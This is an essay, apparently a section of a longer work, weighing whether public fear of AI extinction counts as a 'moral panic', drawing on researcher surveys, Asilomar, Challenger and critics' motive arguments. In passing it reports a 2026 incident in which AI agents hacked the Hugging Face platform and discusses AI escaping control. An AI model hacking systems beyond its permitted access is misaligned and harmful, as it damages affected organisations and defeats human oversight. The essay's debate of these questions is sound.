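Journalists quote people with striking opinions, so a survey is a better guide to what AI researchers in general think. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 of them in 2024. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question therefore also covers outcomes in which people survive but lose all say over their future. Of those surveyed, 72 per cent wanted safety research to have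 a higher priority.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the method using the 2023 survey, which asked nearly the same questions. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered payment and did not mention risk in the invitation. About 15 per cent replied. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that individual answers ran from 0 to 100 per cent.

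Some sceptics refused to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that the survey's wording promotes the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts mentions a small informal poll suggesting that about 10 per cent of non-respondents, or 8.5 per cent of everyone invited, may have stayed away because of their opinions. If all of them put the risk at zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the actual replies, which AI Impacts found was still 5 per cent. These refusals therefore probably did not distort the result much, though nobody can check what the other non-respondents think.

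Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median risk of 5 per cent. As AI Impacts argues, this is evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result. But it also suggests that many people chose 5 per cent as a round number for "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The survey is good evidence that concern is common among AI researchers, but a poor guide to whether the risk is 0.5, 5 or 20 per cent.

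People can also mistake repetition for confirmation. When researchers asked 241 language models the same question, the typical answer was about 10 per cent, but the models had probably been trained on text that included these surveys.

### Asilomar and Bill Joy

Biologists warned about their own work in the 1970s. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources.

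About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match precautions to the suspected danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would put off the most dangerous experiments. The American government issued guidelines along these lines in 1976.

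The feared epidemic never came. Precautions alone don't explain this, because officials began to relax the rules within a few years and laboratories worldwide have since carried out enormous numbers of such experiments. Researchers also tested the danger directly and reported in 1979 that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less likely to infect mice than the virus itself. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter.

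The biologists had overestimated the danger, but their caution was reasonable when nobody had done the tests. It delayed some research but did not stop the field, and from 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria. The case shows that experts can be wrong about the dangers of their own work. It also suggests that a pause is easier to justify when researchers can find out whether they are wrong without risking a disaster, as the biologists could.

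Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, went much further and asked people to give up some lines of research entirely. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000, he warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but Joy thought that small groups would be able to misuse these newer technologies with knowledge alone. He also feared things that could copy themselves, because one mistake could then spread.

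Joy was partly right about biology. In 2002 researchers in New York State announced that they had built a working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and DNA ordered by post. But nobody has used such methods to kill on a large scale, and the self-copying nanomachines he feared do not exist. It is too early to judge his warning about machine intelligence, because he expected computers might be powerful enough for human-level intelligence by around 2030. Joy was an insider only in computing, and he relied on other people's books for much of what he wrote about nanotechnology.

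### When insiders deserve extra weight

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against a launch planned for the next morning. They thought the cold might stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Unlike outsiders, the engineers had seen damaged seals from an earlier cold launch. They could name the part that would fail, and NASA, an important customer, did not want to hear their warning.

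AI researchers have a similar advantage when they describe what an existing model did in a test. Their advantage is much smaller when they predict whether a future model will escape control, because they have never seen such a model either. Company leaders have forecast AI's abilities fairly well, as Todd found, but tend to expect advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks only one of five settled predictions as correct. The misses include Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025 and Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site follows the loudest predictions, and five is a tiny sample, but all four misses predicted too much too soon.

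Another problem is that worried people may be especially likely to join AI companies. Most priests believe in God, but most of them believed before they became priests, so their belief is little evidence of what they learned on the job. Similarly, if someone joined Anthropic because they already feared AI, their fear didn't come from working there. A warning from a researcher who started out calm and became worried after seeing test results is better evidence.

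### The argument from motive

Many critics distrust the warnings because AI companies may gain from them. Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, call the result an inversion of the usual moral panic. In Cohen's account, moral entrepreneurs campaign against a group of outsiders. Here, Luccioni and LaCroix argue, industry leaders are the moral entrepreneurs, and the folk devil is an imaginary, superhuman version of their own product. Their argument runs as follows:

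1. The main people warning of catastrophe are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the leading AI companies.
2. The warnings act as advertising, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be very powerful.
3. They draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as pollution, strain on power grids, surveillance and the use of people's work without permission.
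4. They support licences and expensive safety rules, which large companies can afford and small competitors may not.
5. The alarm is therefore a moral panic that the industry cultivates for its own benefit.

Luccioni and LaCroix cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents from OpenAI hacked the platform Hugging Face. They argue that calling the agents "rogue" made a company's security failure look like the unpredictable behaviour of a machine. This is a good point about blame, but the same incident can also be a failure of control, and people can have reason to worry about the agents even if the company is responsible for what they did.

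The argument is popular on both left and right. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) tells opponents of the industry not to let the threat of an apocalypse misdirect them, while conservatives accuse the companies of wanting regulation that would drive their rivals out of business. The argument also predates the latest warnings. Connolly's *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis* (2024) suggested that the executives' statements of 2023 might be "AI crisis theatre", but also considered that they might reflect ideas fashionable in Silicon Valley.

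Ball accepts that the AI builders who warn of danger may be sincere. He argues that the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that these men now seem to believe it themselves. Journalists then assume that the people who build AI know best. He is right that reporters should have questioned Coxon and Hubinger harder. But his account explains how people could come to believe in the danger even if it did not exist, without showing that it doesn't.

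Alexander replies first that experts outside the companies are just as worried. Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were academics, Bengio did not work for a major AI company, and others gave up a lot to leave companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Second, Alexander argues that company leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long discussion of the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, and in 2017 he said publicly that he feared competing developers would neglect safety. Finally, Alexander thinks that such plots would be stupid.

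His evidence is very strong against the claim that companies invented the danger to sell software, because the chatbots they now sell did not exist in 2013. It also counts heavily against the first step of Luccioni and LaCroix's argument, because the concern is common among people with no company to promote. People outside AI worry too. In a survey reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security experts who took part thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. The survey is not wholly independent, because it was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

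But sincere people can also profit from what they believe. In the terms of Andreessen's essay, one person can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. Amodei may have feared AI since 2013 and also prefer rules that suit Anthropic, so legislators should still examine who would gain from each proposal. The early date in Alexander's second point supports Amodei's honesty. But if Amodei was already worried in 2013, his worry did not begin with anything he saw while building large AI models, which weakens the idea that he fears AI because of inside knowledge.

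Critics also disagree about whether the alarm helps the companies. The conservative columnist Josh Hammer (2026), in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, thinks business schools should teach the alarm as an example of how not to sell a product, although he suspects Musk of trying to hold back competitors. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves report that local and national governments have halted construction of data centres, which AI companies badly need. Both attribute the opposition mostly to concerns about electricity, water and land, but frightening the public could still make permission to build harder to win.

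A motive makes a warning weaker evidence without turning it into evidence of safety. Suppose someone starts with a 5 per cent probability that AI is extremely dangerous. They think a chief executive would warn the public with a probability of 80 per cent if it were, and 60 per cent if it were not, because warnings attract investors. A warning then raises their estimate only a little:

(0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 0.04 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 6.6 per cent

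If a reader starts with a 5 per cent estimate that the danger is real, and thinks an academic with nothing to gain would have a 50 per cent chance of warning about a real danger and a 10 per cent chance of warning about a false one, that academic's warning raises the estimate to about 21 per cent. A second academic who had only read the first would add almost nothing. These numbers are made up, but the calculation shows why warnings from Alexander's independent experts matter more than Amodei's, and why a reader who distrusts every chief executive still has evidence to consider.

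### Concern, hostility, consensus and volatility

Public concern about AI plainly meets the first of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria for a moral panic. Hammer cites a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI had the potential to "destroy humanity". That is a weaker belief than expecting it to happen, but when an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo asked about likelihood, 53 per cent of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). This concern does not stop people from using AI, and in the same survey 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

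There is some hostility too, though its target is unclear. Luccioni and LaCroix describe students booing mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies and activists throwing balloons filled with acid at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam. Protesters' posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures on water use. In Montreal, vandals attacked Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, although he is one of the best-known people warning about AI. Mods and Rockers were much easier to recognise than AI's possible folk devils, which include executives, data centres and the machines themselves, so AI meets this criterion only in part.

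The consensus criterion requires agreement among a sizeable part of the population. The Politico poll found majorities of both Democrats and Republicans who thought AI could destroy humanity, and in September the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing activist Steve Bannon spoke at the same event against AI. Experts are more divided about the size of the risk, but many agree on caution. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The criterion is therefore met for the belief that the threat is serious, although people agree less about who is to blame.

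A panic should also start suddenly and fade about as quickly. Hammer describes a "sea change in less than a year", but he compares the September poll with a December 2025 poll on a different question, about data centres. The Yahoo survey suggests that a majority already feared for humanity's survival in October 2025. Press coverage did surge after Coxon resigned. It is too early to know whether concern will fade, but experts have voiced similar fears since Wiener and Good. On present evidence, this looks more like a long-standing worry with sudden peaks than like the reaction to the Mods and Rockers.

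### The missing estimate

The remaining criterion is disproportionality, without which there is no moral panic. The sociologist P. A. J. Waddington explained why it is hard to judge in *Mugging as a Moral Panic* (1986), a reply to *Policing the Crisis* (1978) by Stuart Hall and colleagues. Hall's group had argued that newspapers, police and judges in Britain reacted to mugging in the early 1970s far more strongly than the crime justified. Part of their evidence was that robbery had risen more slowly than in earlier years. Waddington answered that it had still risen, and that they had no standard for how much concern was appropriate. He concluded that the term "moral panic" served more to win arguments than to analyse them. He found it hard to imagine anyone applying it to concern about rape or racist attacks.

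Luccioni and LaCroix build on *Policing the Crisis*, and their argument has the same weakness. They define a moral panic as outrage that far exceeds the objective harm, then describe the catastrophic scenarios as speculative without estimating how likely they are, whereas Hall's group at least had crime figures. Garland, who finds the concept useful, also warns that anyone who calls something a moral panic is claiming to see the problem more accurately than the people alarmed by it. To support that claim about extinction by AI, an observer needs an estimate of the risk that is independent of the alarm.

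Whether "moral panic" describes these warnings depends almost entirely on the estimated chance of extinction. They will look like a panic to a critic who puts it at one in a billion, but a researcher who puts it at 5 per cent will see widespread complacency.

Researchers have tried to produce better estimates. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged how severe various harms from AI might be over five years in two scenarios, one where governments and companies take cost-effective precautions and one where they don't. Breaking up the question this way is better than asking for a single number. But some experts nominated themselves, and the results are still judgements by people who study AI risks, so they are not an independent check on what such people believe.

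The school consultant José Picardo (2026), in *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic*, applies Cohen's model to AI but admits that "we don’t yet know the true size of the harm". This leaves the most important criterion open. Three of the others fit at least partly, but that shows that people are alarmed, which no one disputes. "Technology panic", in Orben's neutral sense, describes the situation better than "moral panic".

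"Moral panic" can still be an accurate term for narrower fears about AI whose harms people can count, but deciding whether it fits one of those fears does not settle whether it fits the fear of extinction.

### Panic, denial and shills

Many people who used the label in 2026 wanted to influence policy. Hammer called the fear of AI a "baseless moral panic", compared it to the Salem witch trials and Covid lockdowns, and praised President Trump for dismissing it as a "hoax". He is right that a majority can be wrong, and he accepts that some concerns about AI are valid. But his column gives no reason to think that AI could not escape control, only examples of what he considers past panics.

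Michael Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, makes a more substantial argument than his headline suggests. He argues that AI is a tool with separate uses in fields such as defence, medicine and commerce, so governments should mostly rely on the existing laws for each. He notes that both Trump and Lina Khan, a former regulator known for challenging big companies, think these laws already cover much of the danger. Like Thierer's advice to deal with problems as they arise, this approach suits a faulty medical program better than a disaster that leaves no courts to apply the laws. Lind's argument about law does not depend on calling the fears a "panic".

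The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) defends panic in *Yes, you should panic about AI* by comparing the records of sceptics and worriers. He cites a review of 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, which found that all but one were wrong. By contrast, Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that by 2026 hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots and AI agents would carry out tasks on the web. Track records are better evidence than labels, but Bregman compares an especially bad sceptical forecaster with an especially good worried one. He also grants that the worriers' successful predictions have been about what AI can do, which is a different question from whether it will kill anyone.

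People who fear AI also use dismissive labels. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) uses the word "deniers", which many readers associate with rejecting climate science or the Holocaust. The word fits someone who rejects established facts, such as that AI agents have hacked a company, but not someone who thinks extinction is unlikely, because nobody has established how likely it is. Calling that person a denier treats an open question as settled, as does calling fears of AI a "moral panic".

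People use "corporate shill" in much the same way, against both sides. Even Alexander, in an essay against this kind of reasoning, adds in brackets that LeCun, the prizewinner who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. The company gives LeCun a reason to want people to feel safe, but that is not an answer to his arguments, just as Anthropic's value is not an answer to Amodei's.
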